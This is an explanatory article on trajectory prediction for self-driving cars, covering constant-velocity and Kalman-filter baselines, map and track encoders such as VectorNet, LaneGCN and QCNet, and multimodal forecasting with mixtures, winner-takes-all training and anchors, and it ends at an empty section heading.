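# Trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles: forecasting where pedestrians and vehicles will go in order to avoid collisions

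## What does a trajectory predictor do in a self-driving car?

A trajectory predictor is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent movement and the layout of the road. Road users, which research papers usually call "agents", are the people and vehicles whose movement the car must forecast. Another part of the software, the planner, chooses the path and speed of the self-driving car itself, known as the ego vehicle. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), the planner uses the forecasts to discard paths that could lead to a collision, then selects a safe one from the rest.

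### From sensors to brakes

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 40 mph along a city street, and a pedestrian some way ahead is walking towards the kerb. The car first detects her with its sensors. The robotaxi company Waymo uses three kinds, which it describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to give the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works even in heavy rain, fog or dust. Lidar alone is poor at recognising people. Abdel Madjid and colleagues cite top scores of 93% for detecting vehicles but only 56% for pedestrians on KITTI, a public benchmark.

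Detection software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck". A single detection doesn't show how an object is moving, so a tracker links detections over time, for example by matching a pedestrian to one detected slightly to the left a tenth of a second earlier. The resulting track records one road user's positions, speeds and headings over the last few seconds. The predictor extends the track into the future, the planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the controls carry out that choice by steering and braking. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

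Errors at one stage affect the stages after it. If the detector misses the pedestrian for several frames, her track breaks and the predictor has less history to work from. If the tracker keeps a "ghost" track for an object that does not exist, the planner still receives a forecast for it and may brake unnecessarily. The system can also lose an object's movement history when it changes the object's label, as happened before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

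The software in a current robotaxi is less neatly divided into stages than this account suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that does prediction along with other tasks. An encoder fuses the camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries, then a decoder forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. The stages still run in roughly the same order, and Waymo deliberately keeps the safety check separate, using an independent layer to check every path the model generates before the car follows it.

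### The problem in symbols

Formally, the predictor estimates p(Y | X, M), the probability of the future paths Y given the tracks X and the map M.

X holds the state of each road user at each past time step. Each state includes at least a pair of coordinates (x, y), and most predictors add speed and heading. Sensors measure everything relative to the ego vehicle, so a parked car appears to swing sideways whenever the ego vehicle turns. The software has to subtract the ego vehicle's motion to find how each road user moved.

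M describes the road. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a list of lane segments, each with a position, attributes such as a speed limit, and the state of any traffic light that controls it.

Y is a sequence of future positions for each road user, (x₁, y₁) to (x_T, y_T), where T is the number of time steps in the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches. At ten steps a second, an eight-second forecast for one pedestrian contains 80 positions. The target is a probability distribution because the same track can have several continuations. For example, a car in a lane with arrows for both straight on and left may do either.

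Public datasets give an idea of how much history a predictor typically receives and how far ahead it forecasts. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework that combines several of these datasets, lists one second of history and eight seconds of future for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, five and six seconds for Argoverse 2, and two and six seconds for nuScenes. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), which covers human movement more broadly, calls forecasts of one to two seconds short-term and longer ones, up to 20 seconds, long-term.

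### Why the car has to act early

How far ahead the forecast must reach depends on how quickly the car can stop. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres and v/a seconds to stop. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 22.9 m and about 2.6 s. Before that, the software has to process the sensor data and the brakes have to take hold. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) calls the computing part of this delay "pixels-to-actuation" latency and describes years of hardware work to shorten it. If the whole delay is half a second, the car travels another 9 m, so it needs about 32 m in all.

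A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 s. A car that does not brake covers its 32 m stopping distance in 1.8 s, during which she walks 2.5 m. So at the last moment when the car can still stop short of her, she may be 2.5 m outside its lane. A planner that used only her present position would treat the lane as clear and hold the car's speed. If it waits to respond until she steps into the lane, when the car is 25 m away, the car reaches her at almost 10 m/s (22 mph) while she is still in the lane.

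Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 20 mph the same car needs only about 10 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the delay.

An emergency stop is also a bad response to most people who walk towards a kerb, since most of them will wait there. A car that starts braking early can slow gently, then stop braking if the person waits. Stopping from 40 mph at a mild 2 m/s² takes 80 m of braking, or 89 m with the delay, so the car has to start about five seconds' travel at that speed from the crossing point. Horizons of six to eight seconds are therefore reasonable. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced Waymo's dataset, chose eight seconds because they considered long forecasts necessary for safe and human-like planning.

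Automatic emergency braking, a narrower function that many ordinary cars have, brakes when a collision is imminent. A common trigger is the time to collision, which is the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the pedestrian who has just stepped out 25 m ahead, that time is 1.4 s. Braking then is too late to avoid hitting her, but it lowers the speed of the impact, which may save her life. The two functions overlap, since time to collision is itself a crude forecast over a second or two. But emergency braking responds to an obstacle that the car is about to hit, while the predictor gives the planner forecasts of conflicts that have not formed yet and may never form.

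Unlike a trajectory predictor, Waymo's independent checking layer examines the car's planned path before the car follows it. According to Waymo, the layer compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that risks a collision.

### Constant velocity and the Kalman filter

The simplest predictor assumes that all road users keep their current speed and direction. If a road user is at position c₀ with velocity v₀, the predicted position after t seconds is c(t) = c₀ + v₀t. This predictor needs no map and almost no computation. Similar predictors hold another quantity constant, such as acceleration or the rate of turn.

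*SANDO* (2026), a planning system for robots among moving obstacles, includes acceleration when it estimates an obstacle's present state but leaves it out when it extrapolates, even though obstacles such as cars speed up and slow down. One reason is that errors in acceleration affect the forecast more as time passes. An error δv in the velocity puts the forecast off by δv·t, but if the forecast holds acceleration constant, an error δa in the acceleration puts it off by ½·δa·t². An acceleration estimate that is wrong by 1 m/s² therefore puts the forecast off by 0.5 m after one second and 12.5 m after five. Acceleration is also harder to estimate, because the software has to derive it from changes in velocity, which it has to derive from changes in position.

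The predictor also has to estimate velocity. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) calculates it from a pedestrian's last two positions, which works with clean recordings. With live sensors at ten readings a second, an independent error of 5 cm in each position produces a speed error of about 0.7 m/s, half of walking pace.

The usual remedy is the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that combines a motion model with noisy measurements and keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty. Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, write out the constant-velocity version. The state holds position and velocity along two axes, together with a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain each quantity is and how their errors go together. Each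 new measurement triggers the same steps:

1. Predict. The filter moves the position forward by velocity × time step and leaves the velocity alone. It enlarges P by an amount Q, which stands for the accelerations that the model ignores and treats as random noise.
2. Compare. It subtracts the predicted position from the measured one. The difference is called the innovation.
3. Update. It corrects the state by a fraction of the innovation, called the gain. Along one axis the gain for position is P_xx/(P_xx + R), where P_xx is the variance of the predicted position and R the variance of the measurement. The gain for velocity is P_xv/(P_xx + R), where P_xv is the covariance between the position error and the velocity error.

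The velocity gain lets the filter estimate speed from position measurements alone. If the estimated speed is too low, the predicted position falls behind the measured one, and the correction raises both the position and speed estimates. Suppose the filter predicts that the pedestrian is 10.0 m along her path, moving at 1.0 m/s, and the sensor reports 10.6 m. If the predicted position and the measurement each have a variance of 0.09 m², and the covariance between position and velocity is 0.12 m²/s, the position gain is one half and the new position is 10.3 m. The velocity gain is two thirds, so the speed estimate rises to 1.4 m/s. A less accurate sensor would have a larger R, and the filter would correct less.

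To forecast, the software repeats the first step with no measurements to correct it, so the uncertainty grows with each repetition. An uncertainty of 0.5 m/s in speed adds 2.5 m of uncertainty in position after five seconds, and the random accelerations add more. The output is a centre line with a widening ellipse around it.

### Where constant velocity works and where it breaks

Freeways suit this method. Mercat and colleagues fitted their filter to vehicle tracks from two American freeways, gave it three seconds of history, and forecast the next five. The average position error was 0.46 m after one second, 2.27 m after three and 4.99 m after five. The share of forecasts that missed by more than 2 m rose from 2% after one second to 71% after five. Some of that error comes from measurement mistakes in the recordings. The ellipses were about the right size on average, and they found that the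 leading predictors of the time did not estimate their uncertainty much better than this simple filter.

City driving also contains a lot of steady movement. In the three datasets that Feng and colleagues compared, between 54% and 68% of vehicle paths were straight. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (Kim and Kong, 2026) compared six forecasts for each of 19,405 vehicle samples from nuScenes, over six time steps, or about three seconds. One forecast came from Trajectron++, a neural network from 2020 that uses the map and the surrounding traffic. The other five came from a Kalman filter with different assumptions: constant velocity, acceleration, deceleration, left turn and right turn. The simple constant-velocity forecast was the closest of the six to the actual path in 50% of samples, and the neural network's was the closest in 23%.

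Yet the average error of constant velocity was worse, 1.18 m against 0.90 m, because it is very accurate when speed and direction stay the same but far off when they change. The 50% figure also depends on hindsight, since the car does not know in advance which candidate will turn out best. Kim and Kong trained a small network to weight the six, and the blend cut the average error to 0.78 m. With three other neural predictors, one of them from 2025, the same method improved results by 2% or less, so the large gain is probably due more to the weaknesses of Trajectron++ than to a lasting need for simple physics.

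Constant-velocity forecasts fail when a road user changes speed or direction. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver is about to brake at 3 m/s² for a red light. The car will stop after 17 m, but the forecast puts it 50 m down the road after five seconds, on the far side of the junction and 33 m past its actual position. A driver who slows to yield produces the same kind of error. When a car turns, the forecast continues straight while the car follows the curve. If a pedestrian strides to the kerb and stops, the forecast has them continuing into the road, which triggers needless braking. The more dangerous error occurs when a pedestrian standing at the kerb is about to cross, because the forecast has them staying there.

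Ettinger and colleagues measured the error of a constant-velocity forecast on Waymo's dataset. Averaged over eight seconds, it was 11.0 m for vehicles, 4.17 m for cyclists and 1.55 m for pedestrians. A neural network with access to the map, the traffic lights and the other road users had errors of 1.34 m, 1.26 m and 0.63 m, respectively. The comparison favours the network, because only the best of its six paths counted while constant velocity had one path, and because the researchers deliberately selected for road users who did not move straight at a steady speed. However, the car most needs a forecast when road users turn or change speed. Much of the information that would correct the error is in the road user's surroundings, such as a red light ahead, a bend in the lane or a person on the crossing, rather than in its own track.

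## How does a predictor read past movement and the road?

A neural predictor usually has an encoder, which turns the tracks and the map into lists of numbers that summarise the scene, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into future paths. The encoder lets the predictor use information about a road user's surroundings, which a constant-velocity forecast ignores.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a green light to turn left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car is travelling at 10 m/s in a lane that allows it to go straight on or turn left. There is a crosswalk in front of the car, just before the junction, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, 20 m ahead of the car and 4 m to its right. The ego vehicle can go if the car turns left or stops for the pedestrian, but has to wait if the car continues straight on.

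### What the encoder receives

The car's track is a table with one row for each past time step. In MTR, the predictor that Shi, Jiang and colleagues present in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, each row holds the road user's position, size, heading, velocity and class, and a label for the time step. The class is written as a row of zeros with a single one, such as (1, 0, 0) for a vehicle and (0, 1, 0) for a pedestrian, because numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 would imply a numerical relationship between them that doesn't exist. The Waymo data that Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) used in *Wayformer* also include acceleration, rate of turn and the state of the turn signals. A flashing left indicator on the oncoming car would be strong evidence of a turn while its track is still straight.

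The pedestrian has her own table, in which her positions barely change while she stands at the kerb, so her heading and her distance from the crosswalk are the most informative inputs. None of these inputs includes her posture or where she is looking. If she came out from behind a van half a second ago, many of her rows are missing. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting*, fill missing rows with zeros and add a flag to mark them. Their encoder, LaneGCN, takes in the displacement from each time step to the next, so without the flag a missing row would look the same as standing still.

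The map supplies lane centrelines as rows of points, crosswalks as polygons, and attributes such as lane type. Wayformer takes the road segments and traffic signals nearest to the road user, including the signals' states at the current and every past time step. LaneGCN does not use signals, though Liang and colleagues say they would be useful to add.

Most encoders then convert everything to coordinates centred on the road user they are forecasting. Suppose that road user is a car heading north at (100, 50), on a map with x pointing east and y pointing north, and a pedestrian is at (104, 70). Subtracting the car's position from the pedestrian's gives (4, 20). Rotating the axes so that x points along the car's heading gives (20, −4), or 20 m ahead and 4 m to the right. Without this step, the network would have to learn the same left turn separately for every location and compass direction.

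### From map images to vectors

Early systems matched each vehicle to a lane and generated its possible paths from the map. Liang and colleagues point out that this method misses drivers who break the rules, which is rare but can be dangerous.

From about 2018, many predictors drew the scene from above as an image and passed it to a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. In *VectorNet*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) built one to compare with their own method. For Waymo's in-house data, they drew each of the last ten time steps as an image of 400 by 400 pixels, with the road layout and a box around each detected object, and stacked the ten images. Each pixel covered 0.25 m, so a pedestrian would be about two pixels wide. The network slides small filters, three pixels square in the basic version, across the images. Each filter combines neighbouring pixels, and later layers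 combine the results over wider areas.

More detailed images require more computation. Reducing the pixel width from 1 m to 0.25 m lowered the average error after three seconds from 1.32 m to 1.16 m, but took 16 times as much computation. Square filters are also poorly suited to lanes. A lane can run far ahead of the car, and a filter large enough to cover it also covers a lot of irrelevant ground. Adjacent lanes appear next to each other in the image even when their traffic runs in opposite directions.

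VectorNet approximates every track and map feature by a polyline, a chain of short straight vectors, instead of using an image. Each vector lists its start point, end point, attributes such as object type or speed limit, and its polyline's number. One second of the oncoming car's track becomes ten vectors, each about 1 m long. A small network processes each vector, then takes the largest value of each computed feature along the polyline and attaches it to every vector. After three rounds, VectorNet has one list of numbers for the whole track, another for the crosswalk and another for each lane. It then combines information from these lists using attention, which weights each list by its relevance.

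Gao and colleagues tested VectorNet on Argoverse, a public dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh. Using only a vehicle's own track, the average error after three seconds was 5.24 m. Adding the map reduced it to 3.94 m, and then adding other road users reduced it to 3.84 m. Training the network to also fill in hidden pieces of the scene lowered the error to 3.67 m. The best image-based network had an error of 4.49 m. On the in-house data the two methods tied at 1.00 m, perhaps because many of those vehicles were stationary and so easy to forecast. VectorNet repeats its calculation for each road user, but with 30 vehicles in the scene it would still need only about 12% of the image network's computation.

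LaneGCN, from the same year, adds the connections between lanes. It divides each centreline into short segments and records four kinds of link between them: predecessor, successor, left neighbour and right neighbour. Each segment then gathers information through its links:

Y = XW₀ + Σᵢ AᵢXWᵢ

X has one row of numbers per segment, and Aᵢ is a table of zeros and ones that marks which segments have a link of type i. W₀ and Wᵢ are learned weights. In the example, the segment just before the junction has two successors, one straight and one curving left, and its new row in Y combines information from both. LaneGCN also links segments 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places apart along the lane. If each segment were 2 m long, the longest link would cover 64 m.

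Information then passes from road users to lanes, along the lanes, back to road users, and finally between road users. A queue beyond a junction can therefore change the forecast for a car that has not yet reached the junction. On Argoverse, the error of the top-ranked path after three seconds was 4.38 m when the network used only tracks and 2.97 m with the full system. Direct exchange between road users cut the error by 0.77 m when the network had no map, but by only 0.08 m when Liang and colleagues added it after the other parts. Neighbours' tracks probably reveal much of the road layout, which the map already provides, and the lanes in the full system already carry information about traffic.

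The map matters most when a track contains little information. In one Argoverse example, a car spent its entire two-second recorded history waiting to turn left where no signal stopped oncoming traffic. LaneGCN predicted paths that followed the lanes, while the paths from competing predictors scattered and some broke traffic rules.

### How attention combines a car, a lane and a pedestrian

VectorNet's last step and nearly all later encoders depend on attention, which has the formula

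softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each element of the scene starts as a list of numbers. The network multiplies that list by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which form rows of Q, K and V. The dot product of the car's query with the pedestrian's key gives a score for how relevant she is to the car. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of each query and key, keeps them from growing with d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values.

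In a simplified example, each query, key and value has two numbers, and the car's query is (2, 1). The first number of a value represents evidence of a left turn, and the second represents evidence of slowing down. Real encoders often use 128 numbers per element, and those numbers don't have such clear meanings.

| Element | Key | Query · key | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
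| The car itself | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Left-turn lane | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.62 | (1, 0) |
| Pedestrian | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.31 | (0, 1) |

The weighted sum is (0.66, 0.34). The network typically adds this to the car's existing numbers, so (0.20, 0.10) would become (0.86, 0.44). The car's representation now contains information about both the lane and the pedestrian. If she were walking away from the road, her key might be (−1, 0). Her weight would then fall to 0.01 and the weighted sum would be (0.93, 0.07), with almost no evidence of slowing down.

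Encoders usually run several attention calculations in parallel with different matrices, so one can attend to lanes while another attends to people. They also repeat these calculations over several layers. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so a track needs time labels.

Gao and colleagues plotted the attention weights on the map and found that, for cars with several possible routes, the weights were concentrated on the correct lanes. In another example, the correct lane had a reasonable weight but the forecast was still inaccurate, so sensible attention weights do not guarantee a good forecast.

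### Transformers and the cost of comparing everything

Transformers are networks built mainly from attention layers. The computation they need grows with the square of the number of elements, because they score each element against every other. The average scene in VectorNet's in-house data contained 795 vectors in 76 polylines. Comparing all the vectors would take about 632,000 scores, while comparing the polylines takes fewer than 6,000.

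MTR also compresses each polyline first. According to *LiMTR* (2024), which builds on MTR, MTR then limits attention to nearby objects. Attention directly links the oncoming car to the crosswalk and the pedestrian, but not to a parked car two streets away. According to *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024), MTR also makes a preliminary forecast for the road users and feeds it back into their representations. The decoder then has information about where the pedestrian may go as well as where she has been.

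Wayformer simplifies earlier designs, which often had separate, hand-designed parts for tracks, roads and signals. Nayakanti and colleagues convert all the inputs to lists of the same length and compare three ways of combining them. In the simplest, "early fusion", one attention encoder processes everything. In "late fusion", each type of input has its own encoder and only the decoder combines them. The third is a hybrid of the two. Late fusion was the most accurate for models that ran in 16 ms or less, and the hybrid was the most accurate between 16 and 32 ms. Early fusion needed more computing time to match the hybrid.

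They also tried to reduce computation by applying attention separately across time and across space. This made only the late-fusion models faster. In the others, the network had to copy the static road data into every time step, and the extra elements offset the reduction. Using a smaller set of learned queries to condense the input in the first layer worked better, cutting the running time with little loss of accuracy.

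### Coordinates that don't move with the car

Centring the scene on one road user adds computation. When the oncoming car moves 1 m in a tenth of a second, every coordinate in its frame changes, including those of the kerb. The encoder has to process the whole scene again, and repeat this for every other road user it forecasts, even though most of the data are the same as before. With five seconds of history at ten readings a second, 49 of the 50 time steps were already in the previous window.

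*Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) solved this with QCNet, which gives every element its own frame. A lane's frame starts at its entry point and follows its direction, and each past state of the car has a frame at that position and time. The features inside these frames stay the same however the car moves later. When attention compares two elements, QCNet adds four numbers relating their frames: distance, direction, difference in heading and gap in time. The pedestrian is 20.4 m from the car and 11° to its right, her heading is 90° to the left of the car's (she is facing the road), and the time gap is 0 s.

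The encoder can then store its earlier results and process only the newest state of each road user. The map can be encoded before the drive. In the densest scene of Argoverse 2, with 190 road users and 169 map elements, reusing results cut the encoder's time from 82 ms to 13 ms. The predictor can also forecast several road users at once, because the forecasts share the same encoded scene. *MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adapted MTR in a similar way.

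The attention layers in QCNet's encoder require a lot of computation but improve accuracy only slightly. When Zhou and colleagues removed them all, the average final error of the closest of six predicted paths rose from 1.27 m to 1.33 m, because the decoder can also gather information from the map and other road users.

### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) still used QCNet's encoder in *Mode-as-Sequence*, which won Waymo's 2025 Interaction Prediction Challenge, but they changed the decoder to produce alternative futures in sequence. On Waymo's standard single-road-user task, their decoder raised mean average precision, which rewards well-ranked forecasts, from 0.445 to 0.451. QCNet's own decoder had a slightly lower average distance error, at 0.51 m against 0.52 m. A good part of the recent gains on these benchmarks therefore comes from decoders and training methods.

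The inputs to encoders are still changing. *Mode-as-Sequence* reports 2024 Waymo results in which a later version of MTR that also used lidar data scored 0.486, while the best entry from Zhou, Hu and colleagues, which used only tracks and a map, scored 0.467. Both entries combined several models. The difference may come from details in the lidar data that a list of boxes leaves out, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

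Two designs from March 2026 add information about the place where the road user is likely to end up. At 10 m/s the oncoming car covers 60 m in six seconds, so the lanes and traffic that shape the end of its path may be far from its present position. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) sets up a second coordinate frame at the endpoint of the previous forecast and encodes the surroundings there too. This second encoder needs only two layers, while the one for the area around the car has four, because it handles fewer elements. *SHARP* (2026) does the same for each of several predicted endpoints. If the previous forecasts for the oncoming car included both a left turn and a straight path, it would encode the side street and the road beyond the junction separately. If they missed the left turn, the extra computation would go to the wrong place.

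### When the map is missing or wrong

VectorNet's results give a rough measure of how much a map helps. The three-second error was a third higher without a map or neighbours than with the map. But Gao and colleagues trained a separate network for each case. A predictor always trained with a map could do worse if it lost the map on the road, because it would never have learned to work without one.

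An outdated map can be more dangerous than a missing one. If a road crew closed the left-turn lane last night and the map still shows it as open, the attention calculation still gives weight to that lane, and the predictor may assign a high probability to a turn that the car cannot make. The ego vehicle could then start its own turn in front of a car that is going straight. The tracks of other road users can help, because LaneGCN and similar encoders pass information about blocked or busy lanes from road users to the map. But if no other car has come through recently, the tracks contain little information about the closure.

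A correct map also causes errors if the ego vehicle misjudges its own position or heading. At a distance of 50 m, a heading error of 2° shifts a lane sideways by 1.7 m, about half its width, so a car in the middle of its lane appears to straddle the line. Drivers also don't always follow the map, even when it is perfectly aligned. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list turns from the wrong lane, lane changes over solid lines and running red lights among the violations that a predictor must allow for.

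Detailed maps are expensive to maintain because people have traditionally annotated them by hand. In their 2025 survey, Shi and colleagues add that these maps have no standard format or content, which makes them harder to combine with tracks. One alternative is to build the map while driving. *VectorMapNet* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) predicts lanes and other map elements from the car's own sensors, directly as polylines that a vector encoder can use. This approach would pick up a new lane marking as soon as the sensors detect it. But a truck can hide the markings behind it, so the predictor has to cope with gaps and mistakes in the map.

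### How much computing time the car can spare

New sensor data arrive about every 100 ms, and the predictor shares that time and the car's processors with detection, tracking and planning. A car at 40 mph travels 1.8 m in 100 ms, so a slower encoder that improves the forecast by a few centimetres may not be worth the delay.

Published times are hard to compare. The 13 ms for QCNet covers only the encoder, with reuse, on a data-centre graphics card. *SHARP* reports 141 ms for QCNet without reuse when forecasting a single road user on an RTX 3090, a desktop card. A batch of 64 such forecasts took 1,092 ms, and a batch of 128 did not fit in the card's memory. *Mode-as-Sequence* reports about 48 ms per scene for its faster version, which it describes as suitable for real-time use. That would take up almost half the interval between sensor readings, unless the car runs the stages in parallel.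 The time limit is hardest to meet at the busiest junctions, because each additional road user adds elements to encode and another path to forecast.

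## How can a forecast represent several possible futures?

A decoder that outputs a single path fails when a road user has two very different options. Suppose the oncoming car from the previous section has passed the crosswalk, is entering the junction at 10 m/s, and is equally likely to go straight or turn left. In three seconds, it will be at (0, 30) if it goes straight or at about (20, 15) if it turns left, where positions are (metres to the left, metres ahead).

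Many predictors learn by minimising the squared distance between the forecast and the recorded path. For a predicted endpoint ŷ, the expected squared error is

½‖ŷ − (0, 30)‖² + ½‖ŷ − (20, 15)‖²

The expected squared error is lowest, at 156.25 m², at the average of the two endpoints, (10, 22.5), which is 12.5 m from both. A forecast of (0, 30) would be exactly right half the time and 25 m off the other half, so its expected squared error would be 312.5 m². Training therefore favours a forecast that is always wrong over one that is right half the time. More data would not help, because the average would stay in the same place. Using plain distance instead of squared distance helps little, because every point on the line between the two endpoints then has the same expected error, 12.5 m.

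The averaged path leads towards the far corner of the junction, where the car is very unlikely to go. A planner using this path could wrongly treat the lane straight ahead as clear.

A forecast can include several distinct possible futures, called modes, usually with a probability for each. Researchers call this a multimodal forecast, though "multimodal" here does not refer to using several kinds of sensor.

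### Mixtures of Gaussians

Many predictors describe the modes with a mixture of Gaussians, which has a bell-shaped spread around each predicted path:

p(Y | X, M) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

Here πₖ is the probability of mode k, μₖₜ is its predicted position at time t, and Cₖₜ is a covariance matrix that sets the size and shape of the ellipse around that position. The probabilities add up to 1. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) calls uncertainty about the mode "intent uncertainty" and uncertainty about the exact path within that mode "control uncertainty".

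Suppose the car's actual endpoints scatter around (0, 30) and (20, 15) with a standard deviation of 2 m in each direction. A mixture with one Gaussian centred on each of these points has a probability density of 0.020 per square metre at (0, 30). The best single round Gaussian peaks at the midpoint between them, where the car never goes. Its standard deviation is 9 m, and its density at (0, 30) is 0.00075 per square metre, about 27 times lower than the mixture's.

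Multiplying over time steps assumes that, within a mode, the deviation at one moment is independent of the deviation at the next. This assumption lets the network output every time step at once, but it is unrealistic. A car that is 1 m farther along than expected after two seconds will probably still be ahead after three.

Chai and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial three-way junction, where cars went left, straight on or right with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A network with a single output predicted the average of all the paths, with an uncertainty ellipse that widened as the paths diverged. MultiPath, with three modes, recovered the paths and their probabilities. The test favoured MultiPath because the researchers had built the data to fit the model's assumptions.

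### Mode collapse and winner-takes-all training

Training a network to maximise the mixture likelihood often leads to mode collapse, in which the candidate paths become nearly identical. Suppose two candidates for the oncoming car both begin training near (8, 20). Each recording is then about equally likely under either candidate, so training on it moves both in the same direction. They move towards (0, 30) after one recording and towards (20, 15) after another, and can both end up at the midpoint.

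Winner-takes-all training avoids this by correcting only the candidate closest to the recorded path. With a star to mark that candidate, the loss for one recording is

L = −log π* − Σₜ log N(yₜ; μ*ₜ, C*ₜ)

Suppose the candidates now end at (6, 24) and (10, 20). For a recording that ends at (0, 30), the first candidate is 8.5 m away and the second is 14.1 m away, so only the first moves. For a recording that ends at (20, 15), the distances are 16.6 m and 11.2 m, so only the second moves. After enough recordings, one candidate settles on the straight path and the other on the left turn. The candidates stay different because neither is penalized for its position error on recordings that the other matches better.

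Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that this is closely related to k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. They set the derivative of the loss to zero and find that the best position for each candidate is the average of the recordings assigned to it, which is also how k-means places the centre of a cluster. The averaging failure therefore returns when there are fewer candidates than real options, because at least one candidate has to cover more than one option.

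A candidate that is never the closest gets no position corrections. Chai and colleagues also trained a network with five freely moving candidates this way on the artificial junction. In five trials at four learning rates, the network ended up using only one or two of the candidates, although the junction had three roads.

### Anchors, goals and queries

One way to keep all the candidate paths in use is to fix the rough course of each before training. MultiPath, by Chai and colleagues, groups recorded paths with k-means and uses the average path of each group as an anchor. For each scene, the model predicts a probability for every anchor and offsets that adjust the anchor at each time step to fit the road. Because the anchors are fixed, each recorded path is matched to the same nearest anchor throughout training.

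On about 200 hours of real driving, with forecasts of up to six seconds, MultiPath's five most probable paths included one that was, on average, within 0.58 m of the true path. A comparable winner-takes-all network without anchors had an average error of 0.87 m, and a network with a single output averaged 1.17 m. MultiPath's most probable path also averaged 1.17 m, so its improvement over the single-output network came entirely from the alternative paths.

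Most anchors fit a given scene poorly. An anchor for a sharp left turn is useless on a straight road, for example, so the predictor needs many anchors and discards most of them each time. *MultiPath++* (2021) replaced these fixed paths with lists of numbers that the network learns during training, one list for each output path.

*TNT* (2020) fixes possible endpoints instead of whole paths, on the grounds that the endpoint accounts for most of the uncertainty. It works in three steps:

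1. It places about 1,000 candidate endpoints along nearby lane centrelines, or on a grid around a pedestrian. The network gives each one a probability and a small offset, and keeps the best 50.
2. It predicts one path to each remaining endpoint.
3. It scores the complete paths and picks the best, skipping any that are too similar to one it has already picked.

The first step assigns a probability to each candidate endpoint, so it does not average them. Endpoints near (0, 30) and (20, 15) can each receive a probability of one half, while those in between receive almost nothing.

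The third step uses a form of non-maximum suppression, which discards candidates within a set distance of a better one. No single distance suits every scene. A small one may keep two points in the same lane and leave out the turn, while a large one may discard one of two adjacent lanes. Gu, Sun and Zhao (2021), in *DenseTNT*, instead score a dense set of locations on the road, which gives a heatmap h of where the road user may end up. They then look for the set of goals S with the lowest expected error:

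f(S) = Σ_c h(c) · min_{s∈S} ‖s − c‖

If h assigns a probability of one half to each of the oncoming car's two endpoints, the best two goals are those endpoints, and the expected error is zero. The search for the best goals works by trial and error, so Gu and colleagues run it during training and train a second network to reproduce its results in one pass. DenseTNT won Waymo's 2021 motion prediction challenge.

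MTR uses 64 learned queries, each of which gathers the information for one candidate path. According to *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions*, each query has a static part and a dynamic part. The static part encodes an "intention point", which is computed by k-means from recorded paths and is the same in every scene. The dynamic part changes from one decoder layer to the next. Each layer predicts a path, collects map features along it and passes them to the next layer, which corrects the path. The predicted path for a left turn can therefore follow the curve of the side street even if the query's intention point is several metres off.

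*Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) records that MTR and its successors won Waymo's challenge every year from 2022 to 2024. Over that time, the miss rate fell from 13.5% to 11.0%. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the six final paths ended close enough to the actual position.

The fixed intention points have the same weakness as fixed anchors. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) tried scene-dependent points, and a mixture of fixed and scene-dependent points, for vehicles only. Mean average precision for pedestrians rose by 7% with the scene-dependent points and 10% with the mixture, even though the pedestrians' own points stayed fixed. This may be because all classes share most of the network.

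### Why winner-takes-all distorts probabilities

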